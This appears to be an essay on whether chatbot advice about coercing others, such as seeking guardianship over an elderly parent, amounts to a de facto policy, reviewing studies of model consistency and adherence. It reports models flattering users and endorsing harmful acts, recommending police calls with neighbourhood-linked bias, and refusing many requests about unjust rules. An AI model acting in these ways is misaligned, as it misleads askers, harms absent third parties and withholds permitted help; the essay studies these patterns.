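# AI advice given to millions of users as a de facto policy

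## What is being claimed when AI advice is called a policy?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini now give personal advice. Hundreds of millions of people turn to AI about therapy, politics and how to treat others, according to the podcast host Robert Wiblin. Some of their questions are about coercion, which means making people do or undergo something against their will by force, threat or legal compulsion. Because one model answers so many people, some argue that its usual answer to a type of question is a de facto policy, meaning that it has the effects of a rule although nobody enacted it as one. A bolder claim is that an AI that recommends coercion on this scale is therefore morally no different from one that coerces.

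Suppose a daughter asks a chatbot whether she should seek legal guardianship over her elderly mother. The mother pays her own bills and has firm views about whom she wants in the house. She also forgets her heart tablets, has twice left the gas on, and refuses to leave home. Many other sons and daughters ask the chatbot much the same question. Their parents take no part in these conversations and have not agreed to anything, yet they will bear any coercion that follows.

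In the United States, guardianship means that a court appoints someone to make personal or financial decisions for an adult it finds unable to make them. The National Center on Elder Abuse's *Anatomy of a Guardianship* describes a similar case, in which a daughter visits from another state, finds her mother malnourished and confused, and files a petition in a rage at the brother who was supposed to be looking after their mother. The guide warns that the daughter may not have considered gentler options or her mother's wishes. It also stresses that capacity is specific to the task and the decision, so a person with mild dementia may still manage much of her life. Under a guardianship order, the mother may lose the right to decide where she lives, whom she sees, what treatment she receives and how her money is spent. The center's *How Can Restorative Justice Help in Family Guardianships?* (2025)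 points out that courts rarely restore lost rights.

The daughter cannot impose any of this herself because she lacks standing, the recognised authority to coerce a particular person. She has to ask a court that has it. Under Washington State law, for instance, a court may appoint a guardian if it finds clear and convincing evidence that the adult cannot meet essential needs for health, safety or self-care because they cannot take in information or make or communicate decisions, even with support; that the appointment is necessary to prevent a significant risk of harm; and that no less restrictive arrangement would meet the adult's needs. A chatbot that has heard only one relative's side cannot establish any of these.

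### One model and many answers

A company trains a model and then runs copies of it for all its users, so the daughter and the thousands like her are in a sense consulting the same adviser, though they don't all get the same words back. A language model produces probabilities for the next fragment of text, and the software usually picks one of the likely fragments at random. Engineers can remove this randomness by setting a parameter called temperature to zero, but Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why the answers vary even then. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition slightly alters the result, and that order depends on how many requests the server is processing at once. A tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely words is chosen, and the rest of the answer builds on that word.

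Settings make a larger difference, because businesses that build products on a model write standing instructions for it. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models gives the example of a user who says she is a nurse and asks about overdoses. Claude should be more willing to answer if the business has said that it serves intensive-care teams, and should probably decline if the business has warned that users may be emotionally vulnerable. Similarly, a law firm's assistant and a companionship app running on the same model might handle the guardianship question quite differently. The daughter's wording matters too, since she could describe the same situation as "my mother is being stubborn" or "my mother is frightened of losing her home."

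If AI advice is a policy, it is a tendency across many answers rather than a fixed text. That tendency may also be specific to one company. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) cites research in which different models agreed little with one another about everyday dilemmas, though each was consistent with itself. The paper adds that an adviser's stance affects which courses of action become thinkable at all. For example, a chatbot that never recommends guardianship might still introduce the idea to someone who only wanted to know about pill dispensers.

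There is also a difference between advising and acting. A user is free to reject a recommendation, but some AI products can also act for the user. Anthropic offers a version of Claude that works inside a web browser, where it fills in forms and completes tasks by itself. Such an agent could draft the guardianship petition and perhaps submit it, though a judge would still have to grant it. An AI that controlled the mother's front door and kept it locked would be coercing her directly, with no person in between. Under the bolder argument, a chatbot that says "you should petition" is equivalent to an AI that keeps the door locked.

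### What counts as coercion

Philosophers disagree about what coercion is, and some of their definitions would settle the moral question before anyone had argued it. Most of the modern discussion goes back to an essay that Robert Nozick published in 1969. In the simplified version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, P coerces Q when the following conditions hold:

- P aims to keep Q from doing some action, and communicates a claim to Q.
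- According to the claim, P will bring about a consequence that makes the action less desirable to Q than not doing it.
- Q finds the claim credible and does not do the action, partly in order to make that consequence less likely.

Suppose the daughter tells her mother to accept a place in a care home or face a court case. If the mother gives in for that reason, the daughter has coerced her. If the mother refuses, then under Nozick's conditions the daughter has only attempted to coerce her. If officials later carry the mother out of the house under a court order, without threatening her, the conditions do not cover that either, because Nozick dealt with threats and left out direct force. This is awkward for applying the conditions to guardianship, which relies mostly on the order itself.

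Alan Wertheimer's 1987 book defines coercion partly in moral terms. On his two-part test, a proposal is coercive if it threatens to leave the recipient worse off than they ought to be, which usually means violating their rights, and if they have no reasonable choice but to give in. By this test the daughter's ultimatum may not be coercion, since she is entitled to petition and a court that grants a sound petition arguably wrongs nobody. William Edmundson applied the same reasoning to the state. If the state may justly punish lawbreakers, its threat to do so does not propose to make them worse off than they ought to be, so on a moralised account enforcing a just law is not coercive. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wertheimer himself was content to speak of justified coercion.

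A definition of coercion free of moral judgement suits the guardianship question better, because it leaves open whether the coercion is right. Kiener, in *Coercion*, an entry for the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, starts from the use of force or threats to control a person's actions. He separates physical coercion, such as imprisonment, from volitional coercion, which works through threats. On this view, the robber and the police officer who shouts "drop the gun or I will shoot" are both coercing someone, whether or not they are justified. Legal compulsion counts as coercion too, since an order that removes the mother's say over her own address binds her even if no one uses physical force.

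Few people think coercion is always wrong. Every society seems to need some authorised use of it, if only to stop people from harming one another, and Immanuel Kant defended it on those grounds as a hindrance to a hindrance to freedom. Guardianship is harder to justify, because the mother mainly endangers herself. John Stuart Mill held that nobody may rightly compel a person merely because it would be better for her, though one may reason with her, persuade her or plead with her. The usual defence is that the court has found her unable to make the decision, so guardianship overrides no competent choice. This defence does not cover decisions she can still make, which is a reason for courts to grant limited orders that leave those decisions to her. A chatbot that recommends guardianship is therefore not necessarily recommending something wrong. The National Center on Elder Abuse calls guardianship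 a lifesaving solution in some cases of abuse or neglect, but said in an earlier guide that a petition can itself be abusive if it is unnecessary or too broad.

### Two claims

Claim A is that the same advice given to very many people has a rule-maker's influence. It rests on four premises:

1. Very many people ask a model about coercing someone in similar circumstances.
2. The model's answers to them lean the same way.
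3. Enough of those people act on the advice who would otherwise have done something else.
4. Shaping the conduct of a large class of people in this way gives an adviser the same kind of influence as a rule-maker, someone whose general directives are meant to settle what a whole class of people does.

Claim B is that recommending coercion is therefore morally equal to coercing. It takes over Claim A and adds two premises:

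5. A rule-maker who directs people to coerce is as responsible for the coercion as if she had carried it out herself.
6. Whoever has a rule-maker's influence bears a rule-maker's responsibility, even without any authority, without meaning to lay down a rule, and although every user was free to refuse.

Claim A is mostly a matter of fact, apart from the premise that compares an adviser with a rule-maker, and even Anthropic likens Claude's responses to policies. A little arithmetic shows what it depends on. Let N be the number of people who ask about guardianship in a year, and p the share of them whom the model advises to petition. Let a be the adherence rate, meaning the share of people given a recommendation who then act on it, and b the share of those same people who would have petitioned anyway. The advice then adds

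N × p × (a − b)

petitions. With invented figures of 100,000 askers, p at 60 per cent, a at 10 per cent and b at 7 per cent, the result is 1,800 extra petitions a year. A human adviser with fifty clients and the same habits would add about one. But the total shrinks to almost nothing if b is close to a, however many people ask, and a high adherence rate alone proves little, because people often ask for advice about things they have already decided to do. Nor do users swallow everything: *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which few people adopted moral advice that came with poor reasons.

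The number of extra petitions also doesn't fully measure a rule-maker's influence. Two thousand lawyers with fifty clients each could produce the same 1,800. But the model's developer can shift p for everyone at once by retraining the model, which no individual lawyer can do for the other 1,999.

Even if all of this is true and the 1,800 petitions are real, Claim B can still be false. Each petition came from a son or daughter who knew the parent, could have ignored the advice, and then had to satisfy a court. Anyone who thinks that such free decisions by other people lessen an adviser's responsibility will accept the arithmetic but reject the moral equivalence. Similarly, a navigation app may affect a town's traffic more than its council does, but people don't hold the app's makers responsible as if they were the drivers. Claim B follows from Claim A only if influence brings responsibility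 with it, which the number of petitions can't establish.

Someone might also reach the verdict in Claim B without appealing to scale. If urging one man to lock up his wife is as bad as locking her up, then it is just as bad when a chatbot urges it once, and the millions of users don't matter. Claim B is the more specific view that urging an act and doing it differ morally in a single case, and that scale removes the difference.

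### The case that small effects add up

In *The importance of AI character*, MacAskill and Davidson (2026) make a broad case for something close to Claim A. By character they mean the stable dispositions that shape how a system handles ethically significant situations. They argue that character can matter in rare, high-stakes decisions, like that of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be false and did not pass it on. It can also matter in ordinary questions that come up constantly, such as how to vote. Each conversation may change little, but "the total impact across hundreds of millions of interactions could be enormous". They compare AI companies to a single recruiter choosing the future workforce for all of humanity.

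The guardianship question is one of the ordinary ones. For these, the essay argues that small effects add up over many conversations, but it does not estimate the effect per conversation, and a footnote sets near-term effects aside. Small effects also add up only if they push in the same direction. A model that nudged half the daughters towards court and half away from it, for no reason connected with their mothers, would alter many lives but leave the number of petitions about the same. The argument therefore depends heavily on the premise that the answers have a common direction. It does not support Claim B, and MacAskill and Davidson do not claim that it does. They say expressly that they are not arguing for "ethical" AI over "obedient" AI, only that the choice between them matters.

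They also raise the main objection to their own view: competition and human instruction leave little room for a model's character to matter. Companies need users, revenue and public approval, which may push them to give their models similar, possibly flattering, characters or to let each customer choose one. Users can ignore advice, rephrase the question, tell the model to behave differently or get help elsewhere, as a daughter determined to file a petition would.

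MacAskill and Davidson concede that this narrows the range considerably but deny that it fixes the outcome. Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok differ noticeably, and their makers all stay in business. Users often have no settled aim and would be content with any of several kinds of answer. In the interview with Wiblin, MacAskill says that such users are "happy to be guided", and that a handful of companies decide how. Some improvements cost a company almost nothing, because users would find them mildly annoying at worst. Early choices may also shape what the public expects of AI, which then shapes what companies build. The points about unsettled users and low-cost improvements apply well to the daughter. She is asking because she does not know what to do, and she seems unlikely to switch to another chatbot because this one asked whether a power of attorney might be enough.

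The objection also threatens Claim A less than it first appears to, because its target is the idea that a company's choices about character make a difference. If competition pushed every company towards the same agreeable answer, the companies would have less discretion, but the advice would be more uniform than before. For the parents, it would be more like a rule, set by the market. Customisation is a greater threat to Claim A. If each user's chatbot took on that user's outlook, the answers would have no common lean. MacAskill and Davidson remark that the many products built on a few underlying models could widen the range of characters, though the companies that make those models would decide how far.

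A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *AI character is a big deal* went much further on competition, arguing that competitive pressure almost entirely determines what companies aim for and that documents like Anthropic's constitution explain little of how the models behave. The same commenter reported important differences in using ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, but denied that the documents account for them. This is compatible with Claim A, which requires only that the answers lean one way, whatever the cause. If the commenter is right, though, rewriting the constitution would do little to change the advice.

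## Do people who ask about coercing someone get the same answer?

Claim A requires a model's answers to lean one way, and whether they do depends partly on what counts as the same answer. Two daughters with similar mothers might get identical wording, or different wording with the same verdict, such as that each should petition for guardianship. Or they might get opposite verdicts that follow from one rule, such as "petition only if nothing gentler would keep her safe", because one mother would accept a carer and the other would not.

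Identical verdicts matter much more than identical wording, because the verdict is what reaches the parents and a policy of this kind is a tendency, not a fixed text. A shared rule also matters, even when it leads to different verdicts, as most real rules do. For example, Washington State's guardianship law leads to guardianship for some adults and not for others.

The verdicts don't have to match every time, either. Suppose a model recommends petitioning in 60 per cent of its answers to people in exactly the same circumstances, chosen at random. Two such people then get the same verdict with a probability of 0.6² + 0.4², or 52 per cent, which is little better than a coin toss. If they compared answers, they might well conclude that the chatbot didn't favour either verdict. Yet the 1,800 extra petitions in the earlier example came from the same 60 per cent rate. No single user can observe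 this tendency, and researchers can measure it only by asking the same question many times.

### How similar are the answers?

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence that models repeat themselves and one another. The researchers took 100 open-ended questions that people had put to a chatbot and had more than 70 models answer each one 50 times. They compared the answers with an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts on related matters get similar lists. A similarity score of 1 means that two lists point in the same direction, and a score near 0 means that the texts have almost nothing in common. In 79 per cent of cases, one model's 50 answers to a question had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models to the same question averaged between 0.71 and 0.82, whereas randomly paired answers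 from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Two of the Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

At face value, these figures imply that it hardly matters which chatbot the daughter opens. But Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that random pairs were too weak a baseline. One such pair combines a blurb for an invented religion with an answer about doubling the oxygen in the air. Compared with that, any two relevant answers to the same question will look alike, whoever wrote them.

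They therefore built a harder comparison from the original answers, using pairs that answered the same question with different ideas, such as a metaphor likening time to a river and another likening it to a thief. To sort the answers by idea, they clustered the embeddings for 50 questions and had a language model read the texts for 15. The typical similarity of the different-idea pairs was 0.72 by the first method and 0.70 by the second. Between 20 and 32 per cent of these pairs scored above 0.8, the threshold Jiang and colleagues had used for convergence.

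Some of the effect remained, since the original same-question pairs passed 0.8 two to three times as often as the different-idea pairs. Schaeffer and colleagues also found a lot of repetition without using embeddings. Of 750 metaphors for time that 15 newer models wrote, about 80 per cent involved a river. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so the models may just be repeating a common human metaphor. Neither team has a human baseline that would settle this. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one in a small pilot but dropped it because they suspected that language models had written most of the supposedly human answers.

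Similarity scores are a poor way to compare answers to the guardianship question. One answer may tell the daughter to petition and another may tell her not to, but both will probably discuss the heart tablets, the gas, her mother's capacity and the less restrictive options in the same considerate tone. They could easily score above 0.8 and still lead to very different lives for the mother. Schaeffer and colleagues found that similarity was only a modest guide to whether two answers expressed the same idea. The questions were also mostly unlike the daughter's, since more than half of the larger collection they came from asked for creative writing, where there is no verdict to agree on. The two papers do make it likely that models give some answers much more often than others when many would do. How often depends on the wording, since the most common idea fell from 48 per cent of the answers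 that could be classified to about 35 per cent when the prompt included a request for something unexpected.

### Verdicts on calling the police

A better test makes the model choose, and an early example is about coercion. In *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"*, Jain, Calacci and Wilson (2024) showed three models frames from 928 home-surveillance videos that residents had shared through Amazon's Ring doorbell cameras. They asked the models whether a crime was happening and, separately, whether someone should call the police. Calling the police resembles petitioning for guardianship in that the caller has no authority to coerce the other person and asks someone who does. The models are now outdated, but few later tests address the question as closely.

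Paid annotators saw a theft or a break-in in 39 per cent of the videos. The researchers asked each question three times, which measured how often a model's answers contradicted each other.

| Model | Said a crime was happening | Advised calling the police | Advised it when annotators saw no crime | Disagreed with itself across repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.5% | about 20% | 11.9% | 0.8% |
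| Gemini 1.0 | 0% | about 45% | 38.5% | 9.9% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 12.3% | about 45% | 43.0% | 5.4% |

Each model was close to uniform in its verdicts on the same video, but the models often differed from one another. Counting "it depends" as a separate kind of answer, GPT-4 and Gemini gave different kinds of answer to 30 per cent of the videos, Gemini and Claude to 65 per cent, and GPT-4 and Claude to 77 per cent. In 2024, then, there were three policies on calling the police, and the one applied to the person at the door depended on which model the resident had installed.

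These figures probably overstate how consistent each model would have been in ordinary use. The researchers set the models to answer with little randomness, and every repeat used the same frames and wording. Two neighbours describing a stranger to a chatbot would use different words. GPT-4's figures also leave out its refusals, which made up four in five of its responses to the police question.

It is hard to say what rule the models were following. Jain and colleagues tried to predict each model's "yes" answers from the activity in the video, the time of day, the person's gender and skin tone, and facts about the neighbourhood. Together, these explained 10 to 37 per cent of the variation. In neighbourhoods without a white majority, Claude advised calling the police for about 45 per cent of the videos whether or not they showed a crime. With other factors held constant, GPT-4 and Gemini advised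 it less often in whiter neighbourhoods, though nobody had told them where the videos came from. So a model can give the same answer on a case almost every time without applying any rule that a person could state or defend. Its answers may still affect the people at the door as a rule would, and those people would have even more reason to complain than if the rule were merely strict.

Some disagreement between models may come from how they interpret the facts, before they give any advice. In *Recognition Without Authorization*, Tom van Nuenen had four models sort 11,565 posts from a Reddit forum for relationship advice into 70 kinds of problem. All four chose the same label for only 17.8 per cent of the posts. They differed, for example, on a post from a 19-year-old with severe anxiety about large groups, whose boyfriend insisted that they spend every weekend with his family. One model labelled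 this a violation of her boundaries, and the other three chose neutral labels such as family conflict. Having 70 labels makes full agreement harder, but guardianship depends on the same kind of classification. Two models could apply the rule that only people who cannot manage their own safety should have a guardian, and still reach different answers about a woman who has twice left the gas on.

### Siding with whoever asks

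The discussion so far has assumed that the facts are the same for everyone. In practice, the model gets them from only one party, so sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or side with them more than the facts warrant, may be a more important source of uniformity than any view about guardianship.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, a study published in Science, tested 11 models on three sets of messages. They counted how often an answer explicitly endorsed what the user had done or proposed to do, as a share of the answers that explicitly took a side:

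- On 3,027 general requests for advice, people endorsed the asker's conduct 39 per cent of the time, and the models' rate was 48 per cent higher.
- On 2,000 Reddit posts in which someone described a quarrel and readers had voted that the writer was in the wrong, the models took the writer's side in 51 per cent of cases.
- On 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models endorsed the act in 47 per cent of cases.

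In the headline result, models endorsed users' conduct 49 per cent more often than people did. This is probably a difference in percentage points, since the human rate on the Reddit posts was zero by design and the 51 per cent increase reported there can't be relative to zero. The rates also exclude answers that took no side, which were the majority. On the general requests, the median model took a side in only 885 answers. A daughter who asks an open question about her mother may well get a list of considerations and no verdict. If she does get a verdict, it is more likely to be the one she hoped for than a person's would be.

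A model that always sided with the asker would apply one rule consistently, but it would give two parties to the same dispute opposite verdicts. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, tested for something like this with 1,000 pairs of stories. The stories in each pair described the same conflict, one told by the person whom Reddit readers had cleared and the other by the person at fault. In one pair, a 15-year-old is angry that their mother went out for drinks without making dinner, and the mother asks whether she was wrong to go. The models had to answer with only a verdict for or against the writer. Both the child and the mother were told they had done nothing wrong.

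DeepSeek's model cleared both parties in 82.3 per cent of the pairs when the researchers used the programming interface meant for developers, and in 43 per cent when they used the consumer app. Some of this may not be sycophancy, because a model reluctant to blame anybody would also clear both sides. To distinguish the two, the researchers would need to test a third version of each story, in which the writer has no stake. The cause makes little difference to the people in the dispute, since each comes away feeling vindicated either way.

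Across ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, Klem and Peters generally found more sycophancy in the consumer apps than through the programming interface, though DeepSeek's verdicts were a striking exception. They also cite a review in which 96 per cent of 113 studies of sycophancy had mainly used the programming interface. Most published figures may therefore be too low for app users, and the same model may follow a different rule depending on whether a question comes through the app or the programming interface.

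To see how sycophancy affects Claim A, let q be the share of askers who already lean towards petitioning. A perfectly sycophantic model would advise exactly those people to petition, so p, the share it advises to petition, would equal q. They are also the people most likely to have petitioned without advice, so b would be high and the model would add fewer petitions. Its answers would then amplify what families already want, and its maker would have no policy on guardianship.

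Siding with whoever asks is even-handed only if both sides are about equally likely to ask. When a teenager and a mother quarrel over dinner, each can open a chatbot. In a guardianship case, a mother who is losing track of her medication is much less likely to do so than her children are. The people who ask about coercion are mostly those thinking of using it, so an AI that sides with the asker will, on average, side against the people who never ask, even if it isn't designed to favor guardianship. It can also fail the mother in the opposite way, by telling a son who would rather not get involved that he is right to respect her independence.

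### Which way the advice leans

Sycophancy is only one of several tendencies that shape a model's advice, and some of the others make it less likely to recommend coercion. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, compared eight models with human advisers on personal questions. The models accepted the user's framing of the question in 90 per cent of their answers, against 60 per cent for people. So if the daughter asks how to get guardianship, she should expect an explanation of how to get it rather than advice on whether to seek it. But the models also used indirect language in 87 per cent of their answers, against 20 per cent for people. And in 53 per cent of their answers, against 17 per cent, they suggested only ways of coping or thinking that would leave the user's situation unchanged. An adviser with these habits would agree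 that the mother's behaviour is worrying, but suggest a conversation with her rather than coercion.

Van Nuenen found the same reluctance in a setting with higher stakes. He gave his 11,565 posts to four models and compared their advice with the top-voted reply to each post. His leave ratio measures how far the advice refers to leaving a partner rather than staying. It was 0.58 for the human replies and between 0.20 and 0.40 for the models. On 153 posts, many about abuse, infidelity or threats to safety, at least 70 per cent of the forum's comments favoured leaving. For these posts, the ratio was 0.87 for the human replies and between 0.34 and 0.57 for the models.

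Even on the 891 posts where all four models chose a label that indicated harm, their average was 0.39, against 0.64 for the human replies. The title *Recognition Without Authorization* refers to this pattern, in which the models recognized the harm without giving the user permission to act on it. When van Nuenen told them to answer like a member of the forum, the gap in recommending exit shrank by 38 per cent, so the caution seems to be a default that an instruction can partly override.

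The forum is an odd comparison, as van Nuenen acknowledges, because its voting system rewards blunt replies. He treats it as a contrast, not as a standard of good advice. He also used small, cheap models and counted words from fixed lists. The larger difficulty is that a woman who leaves her boyfriend is making a decision about her own life, not coercing him, while a daughter who petitions for guardianship seeks to make decisions about another person's life. A model that tends not to recommend leaving might be even less likely to recommend a petition. But it might not be, because guardianship is framed as a form of care and involves professionals, to whom chatbots readily refer people. A referral to an elder-law attorney may lead to a petition even though it doesn't say whether to file one.

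Research on status quo bias, the tendency to prefer whatever is already in place, gives a second reason to expect language models to be cautious about new coercion. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes an experiment in which models facing moral dilemmas endorsed inaction more often than people did, even where acting might have helped more people. The models also tended to answer "no" however the researchers worded the question. A model could therefore answer "no" to both "Should I petition for guardianship?" and "Should I leave my mother as she is?", giving opposite advice depending on the wording.

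In "Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice" (Environmental Research Communications), Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović of the University of Waterloo tested the preference for the status quo more systematically, though in advice about climate policy. According to ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026), they wrote 24 scenarios in which cutting emissions conflicted with another goal, such as protecting wildlife. They varied the size of the trade-off from 1 to 100 per cent and presented each version once as a new plan and once as a plan already in force, which made 4,800 prompts for each of six chatbots. In one scenario, a political staffer asks whether wind turbines should pause while birds migrate, which would reduce the emissions they save by 1 per cent. The chatbot advises against the pause, but when the pause is already the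 policy and the staffer asks about repealing it, the same chatbot advises keeping it.

Overall, the chatbots advised going ahead about 70 per cent of the time when the plan already existed and about 34 per cent of the time when it was new. Anthropocene Magazine's *How AI chatbots may be talking people out of climate action* (2026) reports a 7.5-fold effect, but that is an odds ratio, and the rate itself roughly doubled. Differences between chatbots accounted for only 6.2 per cent of the variation. This is the clearest sign in any of these studies that different companies' models lean the same way, in sharp contrast to the disagreement over doorbell videos two years earlier. According to ScholarPeer, the researchers saw no strong sign of this lean in advice on recipes or home heating.

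If the bias carries over to guardianship, which nobody has shown, it would protect whatever arrangement a family already has, whether or not it involves coercion. A daughter considering guardianship for a mother who lives freely would hear reasons to wait, and so would a son wondering whether to ask the court to restore some rights to his father, who has been under a guardian for five years.

The same worry arises when the person asking is the one subject to the rule. For *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) had a language model write 1,290 short requests for help evading a rule. Some of the rules were sound. The researchers call the others defeated rules, because the authority had no right to impose them, they were indefensible, someone had applied them unfairly, or the user had a compelling reason for an exception. A screening step kept only injustices that a moderate, impartial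 observer would recognise at once. The researchers put the requests to 18 model versions from seven families, including Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok.

The models declined to help in 75.4 per cent of the cases with defeated rules. They distinguished these from sound rules to some extent, since they helped with only 4.2 per cent of requests to evade sound rules. More than half of their refusals over defeated rules discussed the reasons that undermined the rule. The refusals were partly due to danger, because many of the requests called for knowledge that other people could use to do harm. But the models still declined 59.6 per cent of the requests without that problem.

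The answers counted as "declined" include sympathetic ones that directed the user to a lawyer or a complaints procedure, and the researchers deliberately excluded requests for help with lawful challenges. For a woman who wants to be free of a guardianship order, a referral to a lawyer may be better advice than instructions for leaving the care home unnoticed. The 75 per cent figure therefore measures how often models decline to help people break bad rules, and it doesn't show that they favour those rules in general. Results also varied widely between companies. The GPT-5.4 models helped with between 7.7 and 10.8 per cent of the requests about defeated rules and Grok 4 helped with 58.0 per cent, though Grok 4 also helped with a third of the requests to evade sound rules.

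Even so, the result shows an asymmetry that the studies of sycophancy do not. Models readily side with users who want approval, but much less readily when a rule stands in the way. The daughter's petition breaks no rule, so a chatbot would probably side with her. Once an order is in force, her mother would be asking for help against a rule. The same chatbot could help draft the petition and later decline to help the mother get around the order, without any change in its defaults. Together with the status quo results, this makes it plausible that models may be slow both to recommend new coercion and to help undo coercion already in place. This is a guess, since the tests covered other subjects (turbines, boyfriends and invented landlords).

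### Guardianship, hospital treatment and parental control

No one appears to have published a test of how often models recommend guardianship when someone asks whether to seek it for a relative, across a range of realistic cases. There also seems to be no such test for involuntary hospital treatment, where a family might ask whether to have a suicidal or psychotic relative detained, or for parental control, where a parent might ask whether to read a teenager's messages or lock up a phone. These are among the most obvious cases for the argument about AI advice and coercion, and p is unknown for all of them.

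The closest evidence is partial. In *Blind Refusal*, 67 of the 1,290 requests concern rules imposed by a family, but the person asking wants to evade the rule, and nobody asks whether to impose one. The paired stories that Klem and Peters used include disputes between parents and children, but the verdict is about blame for something already done. Jain and colleagues asked about calling in a coercive authority, but based on a few video frames, with no account from a relative and no history between the parties.

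This would not be hard to test directly. Researchers could write several hundred guardianship cases that vary the mother's capacity, the danger she is in and the alternatives available, and ask lawyers, clinicians and people who have lived under guardianship what they would advise. They would then write versions of each case from the perspective of the daughter who wants to petition, a brother who opposes it, the mother herself and a neutral social worker. A model whose advice depended on the mother's situation would be applying something like the legal standard, while one whose advice changed to favor whoever was asking would be sycophantic.

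The test should also include some conversations where the user asks "should I petition?" and others where the user asks "should I leave things as they are?", as well as cases where an order already exists and the question is whether to end it. It would have to cover both consumer apps and programming interfaces, and repeat each question many times, because a handful of answers is too few to detect a 60 per cent lean. With 100 answers to one question, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, so 60 per cent would be barely distinguishable from an even split. With 1,000 answers, the margin falls to about three points.

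## How often do people do what a chatbot advises?

Even a model whose advice leans strongly one way won't increase the number of petitions unless people ask it and then act on its answer. Researchers know much more about how often people ask chatbots for advice than about how often they follow it.

ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, over 100 million of them paying, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), a Chinese news report on an OpenAI press briefing. TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia* reports that Google's Gemini app has a billion monthly users and that Meta said in autumn 2025 that its assistant had more than a billion. The Polish broadcaster notes that weekly and monthly figures are not directly comparable. Adding the figures together would also double-count the many people who use more than one assistant.

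Most of these people's conversations are not requests for advice. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million Claude conversations from March and April 2026 and filtered them for unique users, which left about 639,000. A classifier marked some 38,000 of these, or about 6 per cent, as seeking personal guidance, meaning that people asked what they themselves should do. Health accounted for 27 per cent of the 38,000, careers for 26, relationships for 12 and personal finance for 11. Legal matters and parenting were among the smaller categories. The daughter's question about guardianship could have been classed as law, health or relationships, so these figures don't give N, the number of people who ask about it.

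Applying the 6 per cent to ChatGPT's users would not show how many people seek advice, because Claude's users are not typical of the public and a sample like this will usually miss someone who asks for guidance only now and then. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) cites surveys and usage data suggesting that up to 20 per cent of chatbot users regularly ask for personal advice.

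### Three in four say they followed it

Luettgau and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, also ran the trial that later papers tend to cite on whether people follow a chatbot's advice. In July 2025 they had 2,302 people, broadly representative of the UK population, talk to OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Eight groups discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, with the model given varying instructions. A ninth group discussed hobbies, for comparison. Two to three weeks later, the researchers asked everyone whether they had followed the advice. In the eight advice groups, 75.6 per cent said they had.

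In the hobby group, 59.5 per cent also followed the chatbot's advice, much of which was presumably easy to take. The comparison suggests that people follow advice about personal problems more readily than casual tips. But we can't use it to estimate b, the share who would have done the same thing unadvised, because the two groups received advice about different things. Someone who had already decided to see a doctor before the chatbot recommended it counts as having followed the advice. The 75.6 per cent is therefore an estimate of a alone, and the gap between a and b could be large or close to zero.

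People were more likely to report following advice that they had rated as surprising. They presumably weren't already planning to do what surprised them, so this hints that the advice did more than confirm existing plans. The result is only a correlation, a caution the researchers give about most of their findings on who follows advice.

Luettgau and colleagues had a language model score the main piece of advice in each conversation for how consequential, hard to reverse and time-consuming it was. Adherence tended to be lower at higher stakes, but the difference was not reliable, and more than 60 per cent of people still reported following high-stakes advice. Adherence did fall, to 62 per cent, when the problem itself was very severe. However, most participants raised fairly low-stakes issues, and the highest-stakes band held so few people that the researchers left seven of them off their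 graph. The trial therefore provides little evidence about advice as weighty as filing a guardianship petition, which would score high on all three measures.

All of this is self-reported, and people may have misremembered or wanted to please the researchers. When a chatbot makes several suggestions at once, people may also say they followed its advice after acting on only one of them. Suppose it tells the daughter to speak to her mother's doctor, look into a power of attorney and see a lawyer about a petition. After one phone call to the doctor, she could truthfully say that she had followed its advice, even though she had done nothing about the petition.

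Of the instructions the researchers varied, only personalisation reliably changed adherence. When the model had background information about the participant, 77.7 per cent reported following its advice, against 73.6 per cent when it didn't. The difference is small, though commercial chatbots may have far more information about a user than this one did. The researchers also screened every reply and replaced any that looked harmful, so the trial can't show whether people would follow bad advice as readily.

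### Measured choices

Experiments that record what people choose give lower and more varied figures than those that ask them afterwards. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody. The study involved 572 people, including the human advisers. Participants rated the AI as much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but its advice had no detectable effect on donations, which averaged £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice.

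This is only weak evidence that the advice had no effect, because the data comparing AI advice with none were only about 2.4 times as probable if there was no difference as if there was one. In the chat logs, the model was far less generous than when the researchers put the decision to it directly. Asked directly, it gave the whole £97 to charity in 20 out of 20 attempts. With participants, it suggested an amount in 64 per cent of the chats, and its average suggestion was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. Maier and colleagues think the model came to resemble the people it was advising by accommodating their point of view.

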